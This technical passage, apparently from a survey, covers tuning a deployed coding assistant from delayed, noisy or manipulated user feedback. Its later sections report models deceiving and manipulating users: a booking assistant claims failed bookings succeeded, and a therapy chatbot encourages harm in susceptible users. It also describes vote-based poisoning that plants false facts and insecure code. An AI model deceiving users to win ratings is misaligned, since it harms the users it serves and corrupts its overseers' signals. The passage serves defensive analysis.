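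$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2} + \eta d G^2 T .$$

Larger steps reduce the first term and increase the other two. The best compromise is

$$\eta = \frac{D}{G\sqrt{(2d+1)T}}, \qquad \mathrm{Reg}_T \le GD\sqrt{(2d+1)T} .$$

A delay of 24 updates makes the bound seven times as large and the best step size one-seventh as large. If the threshold may range from 0.20 to 0.40, the best step size for a year of hourly updates is about 0.0015, far below the stability limit. With that step size and a slope of 0.2, the threshold would take about a week to move by 0.05.

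Drift looks much worse with one-point estimates. Each estimate for the assistant is about 12 in size, although the true slope is only 0.2. The signs of the estimates are random, so 24 of them typically sum to about 59, and the part due to the true slope is only 4.8. If they all had the same sign, the sum would be 288, and earlier analyses allowed for something close to this worst case. Ryabchenko and colleagues bound the sum of the estimates that arrive during a wait, which uses the cancellation without holding the setting fixed. Their step size shrinks with the backlog counted so far, and the operator doesn't need to know the delays in advance.

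The same rule can serve an operator who cares most about the worst sessions. In *Risk-Averse Learning with Delayed Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) minimise the average loss over the worst share of outcomes. They take several measurements at each setting, because one measurement gives little information about the worst cases, and apply each batch when it arrives. Their method needs a known upper limit on the delay, and they tested it only on simulated pricing.

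### What delay costs over a year

For one parameter and a convex objective, the bounds have a delay term and a learning term that doesn't depend on the delay. The table gives the delay terms for $T = 8{,}760$ hourly rounds, ignoring constants. In the uneven case, 99% of results take one hour and 1% take 30 days. $D_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of all the delays.

| Method | Delay term | Every result takes 24 hours | Uneven delays |
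|---|---|---|---|
| Bistritz and colleagues (2022) | $(T D_{\text{tot}})^{1/3}$ | 1,226 | 857 |
| Wan and colleagues | $\sqrt{T d_{\max}}$ | 458 | 2,511 |
| Ryabchenko and colleagues | $\sqrt{D_{\text{tot}}}$ | 458 | 268 |
| Ryabchenko and colleagues, with skipping | See below | 458 | 181 |

When all delays are equal, the bounds of Wan and colleagues and of Ryabchenko and colleagues have the same delay term, which grows as $\sqrt{dT}$. A lower bound proved in 2002 grows at the same rate, even for methods that see exact slopes, so the term can't be improved by more than a constant factor. When delays are uneven, Wan and colleagues' term is much larger because it depends on the longest delay.

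The learning term is about 905 for a one-point estimator ($T^{3/4}$) and about 94 for a two-point estimator ($\sqrt T$). With the one-point estimator, the learning term is larger than the delay term, and halving the delay would reduce the total by only about a tenth. With the two-point estimator, delay accounts for about five-sixths of the total, so the operator would gain more from faster results than from better estimates.

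The omitted constants matter, though. The one-point term also contains a factor that grows with the level of the objective and is about 5.5 for the assistant, so one-point estimates are worse than the figures indicate. The two-point bound assumes the two measurements have no independent errors, but the assistant's measurements come from different programmers. With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.35, an hour's slope estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.5. This would raise the learning term from 94 to roughly 250, but the delay term would still be larger.

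Delay does less harm if the objective's curvature never falls below a fixed positive amount. Ryabchenko and colleagues prove that the delay term is then at most the largest backlog times $\ln T$, or 218 for the assistant. Delay does more harm when the best setting changes over time. *Delayed Feedback in Online Non-Convex Optimization* (Lara and Vega, 2025) compares the system with the best setting of each round instead of one fixed setting, and allows some non-convex objectives. Its bound is proportional to $d\sqrt{TV}$, where $V$ is the total distance that the best setting moves, so it grows with the delay itself rather than its square root.

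A few very late results can dominate the total delay, so it can pay to skip them. Each skipped result adds at most a fixed amount to the regret, and the delay term becomes the smallest possible value of

$$|Q| + \sqrt{\sum_{t \notin Q} d_t} ,$$

where $Q$ is the set of skipped rounds. In the uneven case, skipping the slowest 1% costs about 88 and leaves a delay term of 93. The operator doesn't know in advance which results will be slow, so Ryabchenko and colleagues use a rule that adds up the backlog over all rounds so far and gives up on any result that has waited longer than the square root of that total. With a steady backlog of 24 hourly results, the cut-off would be about five and a half days after a month and 19 days after a year.

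Skipping late results is risky when they differ from early ones. The theory treats each round's result as one number that arrives either on time or late. But on a live system, an hour's successes may arrive on time while its worst faults take weeks to surface, and a cut-off would then discard mostly reports of faults.

These guarantees for one- and two-point estimates assume that the objectives are fixed in advance, as Flaxman and colleagues' bound does, and that the delays are too. Lowering the threshold breaks the assumption about delays if it adds suggestions whose faults take longer to find. Ryabchenko and colleagues leave that case open. In a follow-up, *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2026), they consider operators who can track only $C$ pending results and lose the rest. With exact slopes, a capacity that grows as $\log T$ is nearly enough. When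 only the objective's value is visible, the bounds contain factors of $1 + \sigma_{\max}/C$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest backlog.

### Faults that nobody has reported yet

The methods above require the operator to know which results are missing. The kept share meets this condition because each session's score is due at a fixed time. Fault reports have no deadline, so a session without a report may be free of faults or may have a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

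Suppose that a lower threshold had a true fault share of 2.4%, above the limit of 2%. Suppose also that the wait for a report follows an exponential distribution with an average of 24 hours, which means that a fault still unreported is equally likely to come to light in any coming hour. Sessions of a given age would look like this:

| Age of the sessions | Faults already reported | Apparent fault share | Chance that a session without a report has a fault |
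|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 6 hours | 22% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 24 hours | 63% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 48 hours | 86% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 72 hours | 95% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

If the operator pooled all sessions from the new threshold's first day, including those only minutes old, the apparent share of sessions with faults would be 0.9%, which seems well within the limit. The old threshold's complete records show 1.2%, so the new threshold would look safer than the old one despite producing twice as many faults.

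If the operator knows the distribution of delays, the correction is simple. For sessions of age $e$ and an average delay of $1/\lambda$,

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{apparent share}}{1 - e^{-\lambda e}} ,$$

where the $e$ being raised to a power is the usual constant 2.718. At 24 hours, this gives 1.52%/0.632 = 2.4%. The correction also magnifies the noise. For 10,000 sessions, the standard error is 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.15 once all the reports are in.

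An average delay estimated from the new reports alone would be too short, because the slower reports are still missing. Among faults reported within the first day, the average delay is only 10 hours. An operator who used that figure in the formula would get a corrected share of 1.7% and wrongly conclude that the threshold was safe.

### Estimating the missing reports

Advertisers have the same problem with *conversions*, such as purchases that follow a click on an advertisement. Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) deals with conversions that can arrive up to a month late. His method fits two models together: one for the probability $p$ that the event will ever happen, and one for its delay. In terms of the assistant, a fault reported after a wait $w$ has the likelihood

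$$p\,\lambda e^{-\lambda w} ,$$

and a session of age $s$ without a report has the likelihood

$$(1-p) + p\,e^{-\lambda s} .$$

The first part of the second formula covers sessions with no fault, and the other part covers faults that are still unreported. The operator chooses the $p$ and $\lambda$ that make the whole record most likely. Both can depend on the situation, such as the programming language or the threshold. Because the second formula accounts for each session's age, the fit avoids the 10-hour mistake.

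But very early data can't show whether reports are few because faults are rare or because reports arrive late. In the first hours, the number of reports depends almost entirely on the product $p\lambda$. After six hours, 10,000 sessions with a 2.4% fault share and an average delay of 24 hours produce about 53 reports. With a 4.8% fault share and an average delay of 48 hours, they produce about 56. These counts vary by about seven by chance, so no statistical method could reliably tell the two cases apart.

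Another weakness is the assumption that delays follow an exponential distribution. According to *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017), Chapelle found that 35% of conversions at the advertising company Criteo came within an hour, while about 13% could be attributed to advertisements displayed more than two weeks earlier. A single exponential distribution that put 35% of conversions in the first hour would leave practically none after two weeks. Letting $\lambda$ vary between situations helps. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) instead estimates the shape of the delay distribution from the data, and predicts conversions better than the exponential model on a real dataset.

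The assistant's operator can use old sessions instead of assuming a shape for the reporting delays. A month at the threshold of 0.30 contains about 3,600 reported faults. For each session age, the operator can calculate what share of those faults had already been reported, then divide the fault count from new sessions of that age by that share. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) describes a method, published by Yasui and colleagues in 2020, that applies the same idea to model training. The method sets a cut-off date in the past, learns from what happened afterwards how misleading the labels were on that date, and reweights today's data accordingly. *MTL-MHOL* adds that the correction is useful only where a substantial share of current labels is wrong. The correction also relies on delays staying the same. If a lower threshold shows longer suggestions, and programmers take longer to find the faults in them,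 the old reporting curve will make the new threshold look safer than it is.

Some operators can't wait even for partial results. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains that advertising systems learning from a continuous stream have to wait for correct labels but also need fresh data to keep up with users. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reports that at Twitter, delaying updates by just five minutes could badly hurt predictions of whether a user would click, partly because new advertising campaigns kept appearing.

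Twitter's system therefore enters every advertisement as "not clicked" as soon as it appears, and enters it again as "clicked" if a click comes later. If the true chance of a click is $p$, each showing produces one negative entry and on average $p$ positive ones. A model trained on this stream learns

$$b = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

instead of $p$. If half of the users click, the model predicts one third. The operator can recover the true chance as $p = b/(1-b)$, or weight the entries during training. In live tests, the best methods earned 55% more revenue per thousand requests than uncorrected training. The choice of method depended on the model and data: Chapelle's approach did best with a simple linear model on a public dataset, but all of the alternatives that Ktena and colleagues proposed beat it with a neural network on Twitter's own data.

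An operator can also learn some outcomes sooner, for instance by having engineers test accepted code. In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) proves that if the learner has $n$ examples and a share $r$ of their labels arrives in time, checking $B$ random examples raises the effective sample size from about $nr$ to $nr + B$. The proof assumes that the learner knows how likely each missing label is to be positive, and Gaikwad leaves open how to estimate this from incomplete data. Rare faults also require many checks. If 2.4% of the assistant's sessions have faults, a random sample of 500 would contain about 12 faulty sessions, and the estimated fault rate would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

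### Early substitute signals

An early signal can stand in for a late outcome. For example, the operator might predict faults from how often programmers heavily edit a suggestion within an hour of accepting it. If $s$ is the early signal and $x$ the threshold, the prediction is

$$\hat c(x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, P(\text{fault} \mid s) .$$

The operator can measure the first factor within an hour and take the second from old records.

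Early signals can greatly reduce the regret caused by delayed feedback. Gaikwad cites a result by Esposito and colleagues (2023) for a system that chooses among $K$ options and sees one of $S$ early signals after each choice. Over $T$ rounds, with final outcomes delayed by $d$ rounds, regret grows as $\sqrt{(K + \min\{S, d\})\,T}$, so early signals help when there are fewer kinds of signal than rounds of delay. For a system that chooses among three thresholds every hour, with four kinds of early signal and a 24-hour delay, the formula gives 248 for a year, compared with 486 without the signals. The result holds only if each signal keeps the same relation to the final outcome.

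The relation between the early signal and later faults may change when the threshold does. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.30, programmers heavily edit suggestions in 10% of sessions. Of those sessions, 6% have a fault, compared with 0.67% of the rest, which gives the known overall share of 1.2%. The operator then tries a lower threshold, and the share of heavily edited sessions rises to 12%. If the two fault rates stayed the same, the overall share would be 1.3%. But suppose the additional suggestions look plausible and contain subtle mistakes that programmers don't notice within the hour. The true share could then be 2.4%, even though the early signal hardly moved.

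The prediction is right only if the threshold affects faults solely through the early signal $s$, so that $P(\text{fault} \mid s)$ is the same at every threshold. The operator can't check this with records from a single threshold. They have to wait for complete outcomes at several thresholds, compare them with the early predictions, and repeat the comparison after large updates. Tuning towards the early signal can also lead to reward hacking, for example by making faults harder to spot.

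It is safer to stop a change because of early signals than to continue it because of them. If heavy edits jump within an hour of a change, the operator can immediately return the threshold to 0.30 and lose little if the alarm was false. If the early signal looks good, the operator should still wait about three days, until about 95% of the fault reports have arrived, before lowering the threshold further.

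## Detecting and limiting manipulated feedback

Feedback can be false as well as late. In the coding assistant's two-point test, 5,000 sessions use a threshold of 0.35 and 5,000 use 0.25, with true kept shares of 59% and 61%. Suppose a competitor's accounts supply 250 of the sessions at 0.35 and keep every suggestion. The measured share there becomes

$$\frac{4{,}750 \times 0.59 + 250}{5{,}000} \approx 0.61 ,$$

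and the measured slope falls from −0.2 to zero. With 500 fake sessions the slope would be about +0.2, and the operator would move the threshold the wrong way. More traffic doesn't help if 5% of it is still fake, because it shrinks only the random error. The attack is also hard to see in the totals. It raises the day's overall kept share from 60% to 61%, a smaller change than an ordinary weekend might bring.

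To change the slope, the attackers need to know which threshold each session has. If they can't tell, their 250 sessions divide about evenly between the two thresholds, and the slope stays at −0.195. Drawing a threshold for each session is therefore safer than assigning each account one for the whole day, which would let a bot count the suggestions it receives and work out its group.

Attackers can inflate the measured rate of a rare event more easily than they can hide it. For example, 80 false fault reports a day would raise the measured fault share from 1.2% to the current 2% limit and stop the tuning. To make a true share of 2.4% look like 2%, attackers would have to supply a sixth of all sessions and report no faults in them.

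In *feedback poisoning*, outsiders submit false feedback on purpose. Genuine users can also distort feedback by changing their behaviour because they know the system learns from it. A system can also learn to influence the people who rate it without anyone intending it to.

### What votes alone can teach a model

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary users could plant false information in a language model through upvotes and downvotes. Their attacker chooses the requests and the votes but can't write the answers. The attacker gets the model to give a false answer some of the time and upvotes it when it appears. The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B and cross-checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. For comparison, they also tested an attacker who could write false answers directly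 into the training data.

| Planted material | Attacker's access | Poisoned answers, multiple choice | Poisoned answers, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional entities | Privileged | 97% | 93% |
| Fictional entities | Votes only | 51% or 65%, depending on the version (5% before) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | Votes only | 81% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | Votes only | 53% | 60% |

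The attack therefore worked best at reinforcing bad behavior the model already showed. Planting a new "fact" that would appear in open-ended answers was much harder. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the "fact" appeared in only 16% of those answers. General ability hardly changed. With privileged access, the score on a short general-knowledge test fell from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine capability test would not reveal the attack.

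Honest feedback also gave little protection. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary examples pull the model in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the poisoned ones. Honest sessions do dilute the fakes for the assistant's threshold, because every session measures the same quantity. But a language model has a separate answer for every subject, so it has only the fakes to learn from on a subject that no honest user asks about.

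These results show that votes can put new content into a model's weights, but not how many votes this would take in a commercial system. The researchers tried the first step on GPT-5, which gave the false answer in 43% of trials, but they did not retrain it. Their simulated pipeline trained directly on the votes, while a company may filter them, check accounts or, like Meta, use votes only indirectly. The lowest poisoned share in these tests was about 1%, whereas 100 votes among a million would be 0.01%. The training method also matters. Most tests used KTO, which learns from single votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the reported figures were only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

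Corrections are riskier than votes because users write the text themselves, which is close to privileged access. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, rebuilt two research systems for generating code, one that reused past users' corrections as examples and one that trained on them. In both cases, false feedback led the system to suggest harmful code to other users, and the existing defences they examined were ineffective. They also list filters, caches and ranking tools that can learn from feedback, so protecting only the main model may leave these components open to attack.

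### Caps per account

The simplest defence is to limit how much each account counts. If the operator counts at most five sessions a day from any account, one account can move the kept share on one side by at most 5/5,000, or 0.1 percentage points. If each session gets a random threshold, about half of an account's sessions fall on each side, so an attacker needs about 100 accounts to get 250 fake sessions at the 0.35 threshold.

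Attackers who can tell which threshold a session uses would need fewer accounts. They would keep everything at 0.35 and delete everything at 0.25. About 98 fake sessions at each threshold, from about 40 accounts, would then bring both shares to 59.8%.

Sun and colleagues assume that attackers can create bot accounts, and some code assistants are free. Even at $20 a month each, 40 accounts would cost only $800 a month. A per-account cap makes an attack more expensive but doesn't limit its total size. The operator can make it more expensive still by ignoring new accounts. The cap can also distort feedback from honest users. If heavy users keep a different amount of code than occasional users, the capped average no longer describes the typical session.

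For a language model, limiting the votes counted on any one narrow subject would address the MIT attack more directly, because the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

### Trimmed means and median-of-means

A single extreme value can distort a plain average. Suppose an operator measures the lines of code kept per session, and the average over 5,000 sessions is 40. If one of those sessions were replaced by a fake one with a million lines, the average would rise to about 240. A *trimmed mean* limits this effect by dropping a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averaging the rest. *Median-of-means* limits it by dividing the data into random blocks, averaging each block and taking the median of those averages.

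de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, consider an attacker who sees all the data and then replaces a share $\alpha$ of it. If all that is known about the honest data is that its standard deviation $\sigma$ is finite, the best possible error is proportional to

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\alpha}\right) ,$$

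where $n$ is the number of measurements and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. They prove that median-of-means achieves this, and *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) had already proved it for a version of the trimmed mean. More data shrinks only the first term. With 5% of the data false and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term becomes the larger one after about 74 measurements.

The unavoidable error is smaller when the honest data has fewer extreme values. These are the growth rates for each method, with the value at $\alpha = 5\%$ in standard deviations, ignoring constants:

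| Honest data | Trimmed mean | Median-of-means | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite standard deviation | $\sqrt\alpha$ (0.22) | $\sqrt\alpha$ (0.22) | $\sqrt\alpha$ (0.22) |
| Extreme values very rare (sub-Gaussian) | $\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ (0.09) | $\alpha^{2/3}$ (0.14) | $\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ (0.09) |
| Normal distribution | $\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ (0.09) | $\alpha$ (0.05) | $\alpha$ (0.05) |

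None of these methods help with the assistant's kept share, because its scores are all 0 or 1 and a faked success looks exactly like a real one. Trimming 5% from each end removes 250 successes and 250 failures on both sides of the comparison, and the measured slope stays at zero. Median-of-means needs more than twice as many blocks as there are fakes, so that most blocks contain none. With 250 fakes, that means over 500 blocks of at most nine sessions each, and the average of such a small block can only change in steps of 11 points or more. A plain average of yes-or-no scores already limits the damage from 5% fakes to five points.

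Trimming becomes more useful if the operator first averages over each account. After a month, an account with five sessions a day has about 75 sessions on each side. If all programmers were alike, most honest accounts would keep code in 48% to 70% of their sessions at 0.35, and an account that kept everything would stand out. Fake accounts that stay at 70% to avoid notice add only 11 points per session instead of 41, so they would have to supply about 18% of the sessions at 0.35, rather than 5%, to hide the slope. Real programmers differ, which widens the honest range and helps the attackers.

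*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) applies trimming to preference training, where a false vote swaps the winner and loser in a pair of answers. It assumes a simplified model whose log-probabilities are, up to a normalising constant, a weighted sum of fixed features. A swap then shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, which the operator can calculate without knowing which answer should have won. The method discards as many pairs as the attacker could have swapped, choosing those where a swap would shift the gradient most.

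Suppose an attacker can swap 200 of 2,000 pairs, and a swap shifts a pair's gradient by 1.0 for the top 200 pairs and 0.2 for the rest. Without trimming, the swaps can move the average gradient by 0.10. Trimming the top 200 pairs reduces this to $200 \times 0.2/1{,}800 \approx 0.02$. But the discarded pairs may not have been swapped, and the paper's general bound on the error from losing them is 0.12 in this example. That bound is never smaller than the error the swaps could cause without trimming, so the proof doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. The support for trimming comes from experiments, where hard trimming helped most when the swaps were concentrated on high-impact pairs.

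### When most of the feedback is false

Once half the feedback is false, no calculation on that feedback alone can reliably recover the truth. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains this by symmetry. If half of the assistant's accounts produce data with a slope of −0.2 and the other half produce data with a slope of +0.2, either half could be the honest one. The logs are identical in both cases, so any method gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one. Attackers who control more than half of the accounts can create the same ambiguity without using all of them.

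The operator can still get a short list of candidate answers that includes one close to the truth. Charikar and colleagues show that the operator can then pick out that one using a small set of verified data, whose required size grows only logarithmically with the length of the list. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves a related guarantee for learning cut-off rules when most crowd workers are adversarial.

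A small set is enough only if the candidates are far apart compared with the noise. For the assistant, distinguishing a slope of −0.2 from one of +0.2 with about 98% reliability would take 10,000 verified sessions, as many as the ordinary split-day test. The list may also be inaccurate. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, whose errors carried over into the final answer.

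Auditing whether sessions are genuine takes much less work than measuring the kept share again. If 5% of the sessions at 0.35 are fake and an inspector can recognise a fake, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. About 475 checks estimate the fake share with a standard error of one percentage point. The operator should choose the sessions at random after the results are in, so attackers can't prepare for the inspection. Inspectors shouldn't rely on the users' own signals.

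Random checks are unlikely to find a narrow attack on a large model. If 200 of a million votes are poisoned, an operator who checks 59 at random will miss all the poisoned ones about 99% of the time. The operator would do better to inspect subjects where a few accounts supply most of the votes.

### Bandits with a corruption budget

Bandit algorithms can allow for false results during the search. Their guarantees depend on the *corruption budget* $C$, the total amount by which an adversary can alter the measurements. The 250 fake sessions use about 100 units of this budget, because 59% of them would have been successes had they been honest.

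Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, study attackers who see which option the system chose before they falsify the result. When the budget is known, their method tries $K$ options equally often and drops an option once it is clearly worse than the best. After $N$ trials of an option, $C$ units of corruption can move its average by at most $C/N$, so they widen each confidence bound to

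$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{C}{N} ,$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds. The attack then adds regret proportional to $KC$, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this. To see why, suppose one option always pays 1 and the others pay 0, and the attacker turns the good option's first $C$ payments into zeros. The system can't rule out an option until it has tried it more than $C$ times, so it may waste about $KC$ rounds.

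An operator rarely knows $C$. Without it, Wang and colleagues' best additive bound is $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$, ignoring logarithms. The quadratic dependence on $C$ is unavoidable for algorithms whose regret grows only as $\sqrt T$ when nobody attacks. Such an algorithm rarely tries options that look poor, so an attacker can keep the best option looking poor by falsifying the results of its few trials. A budget $C$ of about $\sqrt T$ is enough to make the regret grow in proportion to $T$. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) finds the same limit, up to logarithms, for options described by several features.

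Attackers do less harm if they must prepare the false results before the system chooses. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) first analyzed this case and gave a bound in which the total corruption, $C$, multiplies the ordinary regret. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) reduced the effect of corruption to an added term of order $KC$, where $K$ is the number of options. Their algorithm doesn't need to know $C$. It works in increasingly long phases and bases each phase only on data from the one before. It tries options that look poor less often but never drops them, so an option that looks poor because of false results can recover.

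Suppose the assistant chooses among three thresholds, and an attacker spends 100 units once. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the added regret in sessions is:

| Attacker sees the choice first? | Budget known? | Added regret | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $KC$, which no algorithm can improve on | 300 |
| Yes | No | $KC^2$ | 30,000 |
| No | No | $KC$ | 300 |

If the best threshold is 0.25, staying at 0.30 loses 100 sessions a day, so the losses in the first and last rows equal three days of not tuning, and the loss in the middle row equals 300 days. If the attack continues every day for a month, the known-budget loss rises to 9,000 sessions, compared with 3,000 for leaving the threshold alone. These guarantees suit short bursts of false feedback, but if the false feedback is steady, the operator needs account checks or audits to keep its share small.

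Methods that weight results by inverse probability are most vulnerable to false feedback on rarely tried options. If the system shows a suggestion 2% of the time, each result, real or fake, counts 50 times. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) replaces these weights with an estimator whose sensitivity to a false result doesn't depend on how rare the option is. For $K$ options with $d$ features each, the regret bound is $\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC$, omitting other logarithmic factors. The second term matches the proven lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but the algorithm has to know $C$.

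### Users who know that the system learns

Some users understand that their behaviour trains the system. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which examines users' comments on flattery by ChatGPT, reports that some said users collectively shape the model's behaviour. These comments are not evidence that anyone acted on that understanding.

Suppose a tenth of the assistant's sessions come from programmers who dislike interruptions. When they notice many suggestions, they delete a third of the code they would otherwise have kept, to teach the assistant to make fewer suggestions. The kept share at 0.25 falls by two percentage points ($0.10 \times 0.61 \times \tfrac13$), and the measured slope is again zero. A filter for fake accounts shouldn't catch these programmers, who are real customers with a legitimate complaint that the kept share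 doesn't measure. The bandit guarantees don't help much either, because $C$ keeps growing for as long as the programmers keep deleting code for this reason.

The operator can reduce the motive instead, for example by letting each programmer set a personal threshold. If everyone must share one, the operator can discourage exaggeration by using the median of their requests rather than the average. Suppose five programmers want thresholds of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45. The average is 0.31, but the last programmer can raise it to 0.42 by asking for 1.0. The median stays at 0.30, so the exaggeration gains nothing. Using the median works for stated preferences, but not for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether code was kept.

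### Systems that influence their raters

A system trained on ratings can raise them by serving people better or by manipulating the people who give them. In 2024, the evidence of such manipulation came mainly from laboratory experiments. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on ratings from simulated users. A booking assistant learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, because the users couldn't see the error. Ratings can mislead in this way even without deliberate deception. In a simulated customer-service test in Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (2026), 80% of the examples a small model learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it.

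In another of Williams and colleagues' tests, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so. When only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with everyone else.

A small minority of susceptible users is enough, for the same reason that honest votes didn't protect the MIT models. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and manipulation raises their approval rate from 50% to 90%. The overall rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points, but the rate in conversations with susceptible users rises by 40, and ratings from the other 98% contain no information about how to treat those users.

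The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Safety examples had little effect even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings, but the booking assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions, and to those where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the model's advice or wording and often expressed regret. The ratings therefore seem to reflect this kind of harm mainly when the user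 notices it.

The study doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour, because it has no ratings of the answers Claude might have given instead, and people who rate conversations aren't typical users. The study also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite such behaviour. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers had little effect on the behaviour, so that preference model did not favour it as users apparently did.

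Simulations may overstate how often models manipulate users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of a model's replies on public policy when its instructions explicitly steered it toward manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't. The rates were higher in conversations with simulated participants than with real ones.

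An operator can use raters from outside the conversation, who are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them. These raters may still miss problems the user couldn't see, such as a failed booking, unless they also get the system's logs. Asking some users to rate the same conversation again a week later would catch some of the regret that an immediate thumbs-up misses.

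Audits also need to target the conversations where manipulation is most likely. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none with a susceptible user, and finding 50 takes about 2,500 conversations. Inspectors find far more relevant cases for the same work by sampling separately from vulnerable groups and from the conversations with the highest ratings.

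## Limiting the size and direction of each update

Some estimates of the best direction will be wrong, however carefully an operator allows for noise, delay and manipulation. Limits on each update keep a wrong estimate from doing much damage before anyone notices. The simplest limits restrict how far the parameters or outputs may change. Operators can also base limits on the harm they want to avoid, by calculating how far the system can move without causing too much of it.

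### Ranges and step caps

Suppose the operator of the coding assistant decides that the threshold must stay between 0.20 and 0.40. If an update would take it to 0.17, the operator uses 0.20 instead. Replacing a setting outside the permitted range with the nearest one inside it is called *projection*. The permitted range may still contain harmful settings. The operator can't limit the range to thresholds with a fault share below 2%, because nobody knows in advance which ones those are.

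The allowed range must also leave room for perturbations. If the range is 0.20 to 0.40 and the operator tries thresholds 0.05 on either side of the current one, the current threshold has to stay between 0.25 and 0.35. Even if 0.22 is the best threshold, the assistant can't settle there until the operator makes the perturbations smaller.

A *step cap* limits how far one update can move the parameters. If $v$ is the proposed move, $\|v\|$ its length and $\Delta$ the cap, the operator applies

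$$v \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\Delta}{\|v\|}\right) .$$

Scaling down the whole update keeps its direction, but capping each parameter separately can change it. With a cap of 0.02 per parameter, an update of (0.06, 0.01) becomes (0.02, 0.01), so the second parameter moves half as far as the first instead of a sixth as far.

A cap of 0.01 a day limits how far one day of faked feedback can move the threshold, but ten such days can still move it by 0.10. The operator should therefore also limit how far the threshold can move in total from its value in the last fully tested version. Late feedback may require even smaller steps to keep the threshold from swinging back and forth by growing amounts.

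### Freezing most of a model

The operator of a large model can freeze most of its weights and train only a few, often in an *adapter*, a small set of weights added to the model. The frozen weights stay exactly as tested, and removing the adapter restores the original model. Training fewer weights also reduces the noise in estimates made by perturbing them.

Changing a few parameters can alter a model's behaviour a great deal. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model through an adapter with eight trainable parameters. When they maximised helpfulness alone, the model's safety margin fell to about −0.9, where a negative margin violates the safety limit.

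Moving the weights further doesn't necessarily change accuracy more. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, evolution strategies moved the weights much further than GRPO did but reached similar accuracy.

### Divergence from a reference model

The operator can measure changes in the outputs instead. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the new policy $\pi$ from a reference policy $\pi_0$. For one request it is

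$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} .$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ between the new policy and the reference policy is zero when the two are identical, and large when the new policy often produces outputs that the reference rarely produces. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes the common practice of subtracting $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ from the reward, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

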